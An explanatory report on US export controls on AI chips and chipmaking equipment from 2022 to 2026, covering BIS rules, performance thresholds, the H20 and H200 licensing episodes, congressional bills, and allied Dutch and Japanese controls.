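# US export controls on AI chips: the rules from 2022 to 2026

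## How US chip export controls work and why they target computing power

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips, and of the equipment that makes them, mainly to keep both out of China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules. The chips are specialized processors, many of them from the Californian company Nvidia. Data centers link thousands of these chips to supply the computing power, or "compute", needed to train AI models and run them for users. The restrictions first covered direct sales to China and have since spread to memory chips, to factories in other countries and, in November 2026, to data centers abroad that rent compute to Chinese companies.

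### The legal machinery

BIS draws its authority from the Export Control Reform Act, signed in August 2018 as part of the annual defense bill. According to BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the act lets the agency keep a list of controlled goods, forbid unauthorized dealings in them and require licenses. The act covers exports from the United States, reexports from one foreign country to another, and transfers between holders within a foreign country.

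It also frees the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) from the usual duty to publish a proposal and take comments before a rule takes effect. Several of the main chip rules have therefore been interim final rules, which take legal effect while the agency is still collecting comments. BIS issued the original controls this way in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), followed by their successor in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) and a worldwide licensing scheme in *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). Companies can get very little warning. The equipment controls of October 2022 took effect on the day BIS filed them, and the chip controls took effect two weeks later.

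The detailed rules are in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which govern exports of commercial goods with military uses. Each entry on the EAR's control list has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). In October 2022, BIS created ECCN 3A090 for advanced computing chips, which it defines by their performance, and ECCN 4A090 for computers that contain them.

Sellers need a license to export a listed chip to certain destinations, but listing does not ban the sale. BIS decides on applications according to its license review policy. Under the October 2022 rule, the policy for most applications was a presumption of denial, meaning BIS would refuse unless there was a strong reason to approve. BIS reviewed applications case by case, with no presumption either way, for chipmaking items bound for plants in China whose owners were from the US or close partner countries.

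When BIS eased the terms for Nvidia's H200 chip in January 2026, it kept the license requirement and changed only the review policy, from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. BIS expected about 100 more applications a year because firms are more likely to apply when denial is not the default.

The rules sort destinations into country groups. Group D:5 contains the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, and the chip rules usually name Macau alongside it. Group A:5 contains favored partners, for which more license exceptions (standing permissions that replace an individual license) are available. In July 2026 BIS moved the United Arab Emirates into A:5 from two of the more restricted groups. Since November 2023 the license requirement for advanced chips has also applied to exports to any firm with its headquarters or ultimate parent in D:5 or Macau, wherever the firm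 itself is located, so it covers a Chinese company's office in Singapore. BIS restated this in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026).

The Entity List restricts exports to specific organizations rather than whole countries. It names those that BIS has "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" are acting, or might act, against US security or foreign policy interests. Exports to them require licenses that may not be needed for other recipients in the same country. A committee from the Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes Treasury departments adds names by majority vote and removes them only by unanimous vote.

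Export controls that name specific companies can miss businesses that those companies sell or own. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) gives the example of Honor, a business that the Chinese telecoms company Huawei sold to a Chinese government consortium in November 2020. Huawei was on the Entity List, but BIS never added Honor, which resumed licensing technology from American firms. BIS later adopted an Affiliates Rule that extended the list to companies that listed entities own, but suspended it for a year in November 2025. The rule is set to return on November 10, 2026.

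### One chip, from California to Shenzhen

The foreign direct product rule applies US export controls to goods made abroad with US technology, software or equipment. For example, it covers an AI chip that is designed in California, made in Taiwan by a foundry (a company that manufactures chips designed by others) and shipped directly to a buyer in Shenzhen. An ordinary export law would not cover that sale because the chip never enters the United States.

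The design files are US-origin technology, so sending them to a foundry in Taiwan is already an export under the EAR. Once the foundry makes the chip, two tests determine whether the chip itself is subject to the EAR.

One test concerns the product. The chip must reach the performance level in ECCN 3A090. Under the 2022 BIS rule, it must also either be the direct product of specified US technology or software, or be made in a plant whose major components are direct products of such technology or software. The Californian design will normally satisfy the first condition, and American tools on the foundry's production line can satisfy the second.

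The other test is the chip's destination. In 2022 the rule applied when someone in the transaction knew that the chip was bound for China, alone or inside a computer. BIS later extended the test to destinations worldwide, and the November 2026 rule kept that scope, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

Because the chip meets both tests, it is "subject to the EAR", and the seller must check the destination and the buyer. A sale to a German manufacturer for its own use would ordinarily need no license, but a sale to the buyer in Shenzhen needs one. The easier review policy of January 2026 covers only exports from the United States, so a license application for a shipment from Taiwan still faces a presumption of denial. To qualify for the easier policy, a chip made in Taiwan must first be shipped to the United States,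 where an independent laboratory tests a sample of the batch, and then be exported to China from there. If the German manufacturer later resells the chip to Shenzhen, that is a reexport and also needs a license.

The controls can apply to a chip designed outside the United States, even if the only American technology involved is the foundry's tools and software. In October 2023 BIS added two Chinese chip developers and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in all, to the Entity List under a version of the foreign direct product rule written for named buyers. Foundries anywhere now need a BIS license before sending chips to them, as the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* explains.

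Penalties for violations include fines, imprisonment and loss of export privileges. Cadence, an American maker of chip design software, pleaded guilty in July 2025 to selling its tools to China's National University of Defense Technology, which BIS had listed in 2015. The Congressional Research Service puts Cadence's penalties at about $213 million.

### The main rules

| Date | Measure | Main effect |
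|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | First chip and equipment rule | Required licenses to send China advanced AI chips, supercomputer parts and chipmaking equipment |
| October 2023 | Revised chip rule | Tightened the limits to catch chips that Nvidia had modified for China |
| December 2024 | Memory and equipment rules | Controlled high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking tools; listed 140 more Chinese entities |
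| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Framework | Set out worldwide licensing for AI chips and a first control on AI model weights |
| May 2025 | Announcement | Promised to rescind the Framework and not to enforce it meanwhile |
| January 2026 | Revised review policy | Moved H200-class chips for China to case-by-case review |
| November 2026 | Remote access rule | Required licenses for chips in data centers that give Chinese companies significant compute; removed most of the Framework |

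The May 2025 entry differs from the others because the public document was a press release. Two days before the Framework was due to take effect, BIS told its enforcement staff not to enforce it, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* reported. The text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months. The law firm Pillsbury says companies were left to judge the compliance risk for themselves.

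### The reasons BIS gave in 2022

BIS imposed the controls because of how the Chinese state uses computing. It gave its reasons in the rule and in a press release issued the same day, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022).

BIS's first concern was military modernization. It said China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions, planning and logistics, and in autonomous systems for electronic warfare, radar and jamming. Its next concern was weapons design, including simulations of nuclear explosions, hypersonic missiles and battlefield effects. BIS could point to China's National University of Defense Technology, which had built its TianHe-1A and TianHe-2 supercomputers with American processors. US officials believed these machines were used for nuclear weapons work. BIS also cited AI surveillance of Chinese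 citizens and China's declared intention to lead the world in AI by 2030.

The Entity List already covered dangerous buyers, but BIS justified controls on the whole country by pointing to "military-civil fusion", the Chinese policy of removing barriers between civilian industry and the armed forces. If a chip sold to a commercial firm can end up in a weapons program without the seller being able to tell, a rule that depends on the seller's knowledge of the end use will miss many of the sales that supply such programs.

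The 2022 text treats AI mostly as a means to these military and police ends. By 2026 the emphasis had shifted. The January 2026 rule refers to securing the benefits of American leadership in AI, and Morrison Foerster describes the long-run aim as limiting Chinese companies' access to the compute they need for frontier models, including civilian ones. This larger goal depends more heavily on the link between compute and AI.

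### The case for controlling compute

A separate argument for targeting compute is that it is practical to regulate. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues, 2024) argues that compute is easier to govern than the other ingredients of AI, data and algorithms, for four reasons. It is detectable, because large training runs need big data centers that use a lot of power. It is excludable, because a seller can withhold a physical chip, whereas an algorithm can be copied freely. It is quantifiable, because engineers can count chips and the operations they perform. Finally, very few companies can make the most advanced chips or the machines used to produce them. This argument applies to many policies besides export controls and is independent of BIS's view of China.

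Put together, the case for the US controls rests on four premises:

1. Compute limits AI capability, so a country with less of it can do less with AI.
2. Regulators can define the chips that matter.
3. China cannot soon make adequate substitutes.
4. Sellers and officials can know where the chips are and who uses them.

The last three questions are about whether the controls can hold, and they correspond roughly to the properties that Sastry and colleagues describe. The first is about whether the controls would achieve anything if they did hold.

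### Does compute limit Chinese AI?

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). If compute limits capability, Chinese models should be visibly behind American ones.

Chinese AI models are months behind American ones. Most measurements compare open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, with closed ones. This roughly compares the two countries because the leading open-weight models are Chinese and the leading closed ones are American. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes a model's score on a common index and finds the first day a public closed model had matched it. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 337. Anthropic's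 Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Kimi's weights were released on November 4, and it grew by a day each day after that.

Other measures give somewhat longer gaps:

| Measured by | What it covers | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General index, best open-weight model, December 2026 | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General index, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
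| UK AI Security Institute | Cybersecurity, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI's cybersecurity index | Cybersecurity, GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The two cybersecurity figures come from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* by AISI, the British government's testing body, and from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so the gap has narrowed on its tests.

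These numbers are a poor test of the premise. In Raschka's data, the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, almost twice as far as Kimi. Amazon faces no export controls, so something else held Ergo back, and the same causes may account for part of the Chinese lag. The numbers could also understate that lag, since American companies may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private.

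Still, the gap between American and Chinese models is smaller than the difference in compute would suggest. Bogaart and colleagues report that additions to the world's AI computing capacity have grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. At that rate, a sevenfold difference amounts to roughly two years of growth. If capability followed national compute, Chinese models would be about two years behind, and no one has measured a gap close to that. The calculation is crude, because American compute is divided among several rival developers and much of it serves customers, while chips that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia do not count as Chinese. But it is evidence against the simplest version of the premise, in which capability rises and falls in step with a country's stock of chips.

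The best-known objection to the controls is that more efficient training lets developers do more with fewer chips. DeepSeek, a developer in Hangzhou, reported in December 2024 that the final training run of its V3 model took about 2.8 million chip-hours on 2,048 Nvidia H800s. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released five months earlier, took about 31 million chip-hours on H100s. If good engineering can cut the computing power needed by a factor of ten, a limit on chips seems to constrain developers much less.

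More efficient training methods let a company do more with each chip, but having more chips is still an advantage. DeepSeek published its methods, so a company with ten times the chips could use them to train a larger model. DeepSeek also trained V3 on H800s, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 limits and sold legally in China until BIS tightened those limits in 2023. V3 is therefore better evidence of what a company can do under loose controls than of what it can do with a shortage of chips.

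A narrower form of the objection still holds. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports Epoch AI's finding that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any earlier transformative technology. A country with few chips can therefore soon obtain any fixed capability, such as a surveillance tool. So controls on compute might preserve a relative lead at the frontier but only delay particular uses, including several that BIS named in 2022.

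Chinese developers have described chips as a constraint. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem, but the bans on advanced chips were. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then head of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers used up most of his team's compute, while OpenAI could devote a great deal to research. Such remarks are also convenient explanations for being behind. DeepSeek's December 2025 technical report on its V3.2 model is harder to discount because it attributes a specific weakness, the model's narrower knowledge of the world, to less training compute and proposes more compute as the remedy.

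Lin's complaint also suggests a limit of the benchmarks. A score comes from running one model on one set of questions, so it does not measure how many customers a company can serve or how many experiments its researchers can run at once. A shortage of chips may well reduce both before it affects benchmark scores.

Even if the measurements were perfect, a small gap would not prove that the controls had failed, because Chinese developers were never limited to the chips the controls were supposed to leave them. They had stockpiled chips. The Congressional Research Service notes that BIS's slow rulemaking could signal upcoming restrictions, and that Chinese antitrust terms from 2020 oblige Nvidia to let customers there buy a year's supply of its processors. They also had licensed chips after BIS approved sales of Nvidia's reduced H20 in August 2025, and smuggled chips, of which trade data suggest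 $3 billion worth reached China through Malaysia, according to Stewart. Developers could also rent access to chips in data centers abroad. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), BIS described the November 2026 rule as a way to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around the restrictions.

The relevant comparison is with how far ahead or behind Chinese models would be if their developers had been able to buy chips freely since 2022, which nobody can observe. The developers' own accounts make it likely that their models would be closer to US models than they are, though the present evidence doesn't show by how much. But the more this defense of the first premise attributes China's progress to smuggled and rented chips, the more it weakens the fourth premise, which requires sellers and officials to know where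 the chips are and who is using them.

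## Which AI chips may be sold to China: performance limits and licenses

For the controls to work, BIS has to define the chips that matter for AI in a way that chip designers can't work around. Nvidia announced a new chip for Chinese buyers about a month after the October 2022 rule. Since then BIS has rewritten its test, used a letter to restrict another chip that fell below the test's limits, and set a separate, much higher limit below which it will consider allowing sales.

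### The 2022 test and the A800

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security required a license only for chips that had a processing performance of 4,800 or more and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more. The data rate included all of a chip's connections except those to working memory.

The performance figure is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of those operations. Multiplying by bit length corrects for the fact that AI chips run faster on shorter numbers. For example, 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second and 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second both give a figure of 4,800. Exporters use the highest value the chip can reach, but they leave out the extra speed some chips gain by skipping zeros.

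Nvidia's data sheet for the A100, a data center chip launched in 2020, lists 624 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Multiplying 624 by the bit length of 8 gives 4,992. The chip's NVLink connection, which joins it to other Nvidia chips, runs at 600 GB/s. The A100 therefore met both conditions and needed a license.

Nvidia replaced the A100 with the A800 for the Chinese market. According to a Lenovo Press guide, the only difference was that the A800's NVLink ran at 400 GB/s instead of 600. The A800's performance score of 4,992 was still over the limit, but the rule restricted only chips that also met the transfer-rate condition, and the A800 did not.

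The transfer condition made some sense because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange partial results, and slow links leave the chips waiting. A fast chip with slow links, such as one in a gaming computer, seemed less of a worry. But BIS set no processing limit for chips with slower links. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H800, had the processing power of its flagship H100, about 15,800 on the BIS scale, and Nvidia could sell it freely because its NVLink also ran at 400 GB/s. Engineers can work around slow links by arranging the computation so that chips exchange less data, as DeepSeek did when it trained V3 on H800s.

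### The 2023 test and the H20

By October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had learned that chips below its limits offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability" (BIS, 2023). In its revised rule, BIS dropped the transfer condition and judged chips on two measures.

One is total processing performance (TPP), a tidier version of the 2022 figure:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length, summed over all the chip's processing units

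MacTOPS is the number of multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions. The formula multiplies it by 2 because each step counts as two operations. The A100 and A800 still scored 4,992, and BIS kept the limit of 4,800, so the A800 now needed a license, as did the H800.

The other measure is performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's applicable die area in square millimeters. BIS added it to stop buyers from combining many smaller chips into a system as powerful as one built from restricted chips. A chip with a TPP of 1,600 on a 200-square-millimeter die is far below 4,800, but it still requires a license because its density is 8. Only silicon made with modern, non-planar transistors counts toward the area, so a designer can't lower the density by adding cheap silicon from an older process.

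Nvidia designed the H20 to fit under these limits. The hardware dealer Viperatech lists it at 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of 2,368. Its die measures about 814 square millimeters, so its density is about 2.9. BIS had set four thresholds, and the H20 stayed outside all of them:

| 2023 threshold | Why the H20 (TPP 2,368, density 2.9) fell outside |
|---|---|
| TPP of 4,800 or more | TPP is about half the limit |
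| TPP of 1,600 or more, with density of 5.92 or more | Density is about half the limit |
| TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800, with density from 1.6 up to 5.92 | TPP is 32 points short |
| TPP of 1,600 or more, with density from 3.2 up to 5.92 | Density is about 9% short |

A chip about 1.4% faster would have met the third threshold, though Nvidia might still have been able to sell it. BIS created a license exception for data center chips in the two lower bands, under which a seller notified the agency and waited 25 days for an objection. Because Nvidia's chip stayed below the bands, the company did not have to notify BIS or wait.

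### Memory bandwidth

The 2023 test measures how fast a chip calculates but does not cover memory bandwidth, the speed at which the chip reads data from its own memory. The H20 has only 15% of the H100's TPP, but its memory bandwidth is higher, at 4,000 GB/s compared with 3,350 GB/s on Nvidia's H100 data sheet.

Memory bandwidth matters most for running models. A language model produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip reads the model's parameters from memory and performs roughly two operations with each one. If a model with 70 billion one-byte parameters is serving a single user, each token requires reading 70 gigabytes. The H20 can therefore produce at most 57 tokens a second, and the H100 at most 48. The H20's processors could do the arithmetic for more than 2,000 tokens a second, so they spend most of their time waiting for data from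 memory.

The comparison changes when a chip serves many users at once, as data centers normally do. The chip can read the parameters once for a whole group of requests, but each added request requires more arithmetic. In this example the H20 reaches the limit of its processors at about 37 simultaneous requests and the H100 at about 295, so a busy H100 produces far more text. Memory speed matters more again in long conversations, because the chip must also reread each user's stored context for every token.

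The H20 was therefore poor for training models but fairly good for running them. BIS wrote the 2023 limits with training in mind, but the distinction between training and running models has since become less useful. Developers now improve models' reasoning by having them generate very large numbers of trial answers, so a chip that runs models well also helps train them.

### The H20, from letter to revenue share

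In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia by letter that it needed a license to sell the H20 to China. BIS can impose a requirement on one company this way without publishing a rule. According to Nvidia's filing with US securities regulators, the letter also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. The 2023 test had left out both properties. The government said it was concerned that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer.

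Nvidia warned investors of charges of up to $5.5 billion for inventory and purchase commitments it could no longer use, and eventually recorded $4.5 billion.

The government reversed its position in July, when Nvidia announced that officials had assured it that it would receive licenses. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the change to trade talks with China over rare-earth magnets. In August President Trump said that Nvidia would pay the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China, and that he had first asked for 20%. AMD, Nvidia's main American rival, accepted the same terms for its MI308. Later that month Nvidia told investors that the government had not published a regulation to put the arrangement into effect.

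By then Beijing was discouraging purchases. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia at the end of July to explain alleged "backdoors" in the H20, though Nvidia denied there were any, and officials pressed Chinese companies to avoid the chip. Nvidia's H20 sales fell from $4.6 billion in the quarter when the letter arrived to about $50 million in the quarter that ended in October 2025.

### The January 2026 rule

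In December 2025 Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, a much stronger chip, to approved Chinese customers. BIS wrote the terms into a rule that took effect on January 15, 2026. To get case-by-case review, an exporter has to go through these steps:

1. Show that the chip has a TPP under 21,000 and total memory bandwidth under 6,500 GB/s. The chip must also have been commercially available in the United States when BIS published the rule.
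2. Show that total exports of that chip to China and Macau will stay within 50% of the amount shipped to American customers for use in the United States. The count starts when American sales of the chip began.
3. Certify that the exports will not delay any American order for the company's advanced chips, or divert foundry capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users.
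4. Confirm that the chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons use, and describe the customer's physical security and its procedures for screening its own users. The exporter also lists remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran.
5. Have an American laboratory with no stake in the sale test each shipment in the United States.

Customers that rent out the chips also need BIS's agreement before they pass the weights (learned parameters) of a model trained on those chips to anyone not named in the application.

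The Bureau of Industry and Security names the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples of chips that qualify. The performance limits fit AMD's chip far more tightly than Nvidia's:

| Chip | TPP | Share of TPP limit | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Share of bandwidth limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 11% | 4,000 | 62% |
| H200 | 15,832 | 75% | 4,800 | 74% |
| MI325X | about 20,920 | 99.6% | 6,000 | 92% |
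| B200 | about 36,000 | 171% | 8,000 | 123% |

The H200 figures come from Nvidia, but the speed given here is half the advertised one, which includes the gain from skipping zeros. The B200, from the next generation, Blackwell, exceeds both limits.

In 2026 BIS added the memory measure missing in 2023 but stopped using density. The H200's density is about 19, more than three times the highest 2023 threshold. In 2023 BIS had worried that buyers would make up for weaker chips by buying more of them. The main protection against this is now the 50% cap. Because the cap counts all past American sales of a product, an older chip that sold well in the US can be sold to China in large numbers. A chip made only for China, as the A800, H800 and H20 were, can't qualify.

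Other routes keep the presumption of denial. For example, an application to send H200s to a company in Shenzhen can get case-by-case review, but an application to send the same chips to that company's Singapore subsidiary can't.

### The 25% tariff

Trump had promised that the United States would receive 25% of H200 sales, according to the news site ArcaMax. Collecting the money as a charge on exports would have been legally risky. The Constitution prohibits taxes and duties on "Articles exported from any State", and the Export Control Reform Act prohibits fees for processing license applications. In 1998 the Supreme Court struck down a harbor charge on exports because it depended on the value of the cargo instead of the services exporters used, and a charge based on a percentage of revenue looks similar.

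Nvidia's agreement to the earlier 15% arrangement is a weak defense of it, since a company that can't get a license without paying has little choice. Defenders could also argue that the statute bars a fee for considering an application but does not mention a share of the resulting sales.

For the H200, the administration used an import tariff. The foundry TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, and the US government charges 25% when they enter the United States for testing on their way to China, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Trump imposed the tariff under a 1962 trade law that allows import duties for national security reasons, and he exempted chips for American data centers.

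The Constitution bans taxes on exports, so a tariff on imports is much easier to defend in court. Critics can still object that this tariff is effectively an export tax, because the chips enter the country only to be exported. But the companies best placed to sue are Nvidia and AMD, and they wanted the licenses.

### Licenses and deliveries

BIS approved far more chips than China received. In November 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published licensing records that BIS normally keeps confidential. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026) reports that companies had asked to sell 3.4 million chips to China and that BIS had approved more than 879,000. The figures cover Nvidia and AMD chips from December 2025 through May 2026. Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales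 To China In Six Months* (2026) lists 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD.

All four companies are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies. The January rule excludes "military end users" under a separate definition in the EAR, so being on the Pentagon's list doesn't by itself disqualify a company. This suggests the exclusion is narrower than many readers would assume.

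US records mark the approvals "Approved, not shipped" (EconoTimes, *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress in July that "very few" H200s had reached China or Hong Kong (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, 2026). The US government does not seem to have been the main obstacle. Three people told The Information that Kessler had pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster.

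Beijing had been holding back Nvidia's H200 chips, but in August it allowed the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent. According to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, the US was thought to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, and most of them had to stay outside the mainland. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* reported that many were to remain in Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them.

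According to the reports in AsiaOne, several large Chinese internet companies had about 10,000 H200s each by November, and around 600,000 more were in storage in Hong Kong. Nvidia said it had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in the quarter that ended on October 25. That is only $4,000 per stored chip, a small fraction of an H200's price, so either Nvidia had not yet counted most of the stored chips as sold or the estimate of 600,000 is too high.

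On November 17, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping these chips to China and had left them out of its forecast, but she gave no reason.

### Should the United States sell weaker chips?

The main argument for selling AI chips to China is that it keeps Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Nvidia's chips come with CUDA, software that most AI developers already know, and moving a large project to Huawei's chips takes time and skilled engineers. As long as Chinese companies can buy from Nvidia, they have less reason to switch, and Huawei loses revenue and customers who would help it improve. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in July 2025 that the aim was to sell China enough to get its developers "addicted" to American technology, while holding back the best chips.

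Opponents reply that the chips add to China's computing power immediately and that nobody can take them back. Ten thousand H200s are about five times as many chips as DeepSeek used to train V3, and each has the same TPP as the H800s DeepSeek used. Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026) reports that expert witnesses at a House hearing in January 2026 doubted that China was about to overtake the United States in AI, but warned that more American chips could speed up China's AI and military programs.

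Whether making China dependent on US chips is worth giving it more compute depends largely on whether Beijing will allow that dependence. So far, Beijing's actions weaken the case for selling. It discouraged purchases of the H20 and then rationed the H200, even though Chinese companies wanted far more of them. Those companies had also learned from the April 2025 letter that Washington could cut off their supply almost overnight. Dependence gives Washington leverage only if it might stop selling, and that possibility is China's best reason to build its own chips.

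So far, rationing has also limited the harm that opponents feared. But if Beijing releases the chips in Hong Kong, China could gain a large amount of compute while becoming only as dependent as it chose to be.

In that case the sellers' own argument would count against the sales.

### Bills in Congress

Mast introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act in December 2025, days after Trump's H200 announcement. The bill would treat chip exports much like arms sales. The administration would have to notify Congress before licensing chips at or above the H20's level for China and other adversaries, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval* (2025). Lawmakers would have 30 days to review each sale.

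The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026 despite White House opposition, Roll Call (2026) reported. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, endorsed a post arguing that the bill would weaken the president's position against China. The SAFE Chips Act, introduced in early December 2025, also aimed to keep advanced AI processors from China, Iran, North Korea and Russia, according to Tom's Hardware.

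Another proposal, the GAIN AI Act, would have given American buyers priority over Chinese ones. Congress left it out of the annual defense bill in December 2025, but the January rule's supply certifications serve much the same purpose.

None of these bills had replaced the January policy by November 2026. A committee vote only sends a bill to the full House, and Congress would need a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override a Trump veto. Mast released the licensing records that month under a power he already had from the Export Control Reform Act. The committee also said the records showed Nvidia asking to rely on possible smuggling fronts to supply its Chinese customers.

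## Controls on making advanced chips: equipment, memory, foundries and allies

A limit on chip sales won't hold for long if China can make the same chips itself. BIS controls equipment as well because domestic production is another way to obtain the chips, according to its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). Equipment also stays useful longer than AI chips, which are outdated within a few years, while a lithography machine can produce wafers for decades.

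### What the machines do

A chip plant builds circuits on a silicon wafer in dozens of layers. Deposition tools lay down thin films, sometimes one layer of atoms at a time. Lithography machines project a pattern onto a light-sensitive coating on top, and etching tools remove the film wherever the pattern leaves it bare.

Lithography sets the limit on how small the features can be. For a single exposure, the limit is:

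half-pitch = k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The smallest half-pitch a lithography machine can print in a single exposure is k times the wavelength of its light, divided by its numerical aperture. Half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next, and numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics can focus. The factor k depends on the process but can't go below 0.25. The best deep ultraviolet machines, called immersion machines because they keep a film of water between the lens and the wafer, use light of 193 nanometers (nm). Their aperture is 1.35, so their limit is about 36 nm. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light of 13.5 nm with an aperture of 0.33, so their limit is about 10 nm. Only the Dutch company ASML sells EUV machines, and it has never shipped one to China.

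Chipmakers can get past the 36 nm limit by splitting a dense pattern into several exposures. SMIC, China's largest foundry, made a 7 nm-class phone processor for Huawei this way in 2023. "7 nm" is the name of a manufacturing generation, or node, and no longer describes a dimension. Each extra exposure needs more deposition and etching, and it has to line up with the previous one to within a few nanometers. Errors add up, so fewer of the finished chips work. Regulators therefore rank immersion machines by "overlay", or how accurately they line up one exposure with another.

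### The US equipment rules of 2022 and 2023

In October 2022 BIS tied many of its equipment controls to what a Chinese plant produced. It counted a plant as advanced if it made any of these:

- logic chips (processors) with non-planar transistors, or at a node of 16/14 nm or below
- DRAM, the working memory in computers, with a half-pitch of 18 nm or less
- NAND flash, used for storage, with 128 layers or more

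Exporters needed a license to send such a plant anything subject to the EAR, even goods that otherwise needed none. A short list of specialized tools needed a license for any plant in China.

BIS also required American citizens, permanent residents and companies to get a license before supporting production at an advanced Chinese plant, even if they were working on foreign equipment outside the EAR. For example, an American engineer needed a license to repair a Dutch machine there. US toolmakers pulled staff out of the Chinese memory maker YMTC, and ASML told its American employees to stop serving Chinese customers.

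Many companies objected that the US had acted alone. They argued that Chinese plants would turn to foreign tools and that foreign toolmakers would "design out" American parts to escape the rules. Others found mistakes in the details. One pointed out that an entry for tungsten deposition tools covered machines that plants had used for 90 nm chips for over two decades. BIS answered these comments in *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), saying the threat was too urgent to wait for the Wassenaar Arrangement, the group through which 42 countries coordinate export controls.

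The 2023 rule covered more types of chipmaking tools and extended the license requirement from China and Macau to every country under a US arms embargo. It also loosened the restriction on Americans who work for companies based in the US or closely allied countries, and gave toolmakers more time to find parts suppliers outside the embargoed countries.

Foreign goods normally fall outside the EAR if American content makes up only a small share of their value. BIS removed that allowance for some older immersion machines bound for advanced plants, a change that directly affected ASML. A single American part could then bring such a machine under US control. The change didn't apply if the exporting country had its own controls on the machine.

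### The Dutch and Japanese rules

By then the Netherlands and Japan had rules of their own. The Dutch trade ministry's regulation, which took effect on September 1, 2023, requires a license to export certain deposition tools, EUV equipment, and immersion lithography machines with an overlay of 1.5 nm or better, which means ASML's NXT:2000i and later models. In September 2024 the ministry extended the requirement to the older NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, over which BIS had claimed jurisdiction in 2023. ASML has since applied to the Dutch government for those licenses instead of the US government.

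Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry added 23 categories of equipment to its control list on July 23, 2023. Eleven are for deposition, four for lithography, three for etching and three for cleaning, with one each for heat treatment and inspection.

| Government | Equipment | Destinations | Limits on its own nationals' support |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Listed tools, plus anything for an advanced plant | China, Macau and other arms-embargoed countries | Yes |
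| Netherlands | EUV and immersion lithography, some deposition | Everywhere outside the EU | None comparable |
| Japan | 23 categories | Everywhere, with easier terms for 42 countries and regions | None comparable |

The Dutch and Japanese controls don't name China as their target. The larger difference is that they cover only listed machines, while the US rule also restricts sales based on which plant is buying. A Dutch or Japanese company can therefore sell an unlisted tool to an advanced Chinese plant when an American competitor can't.

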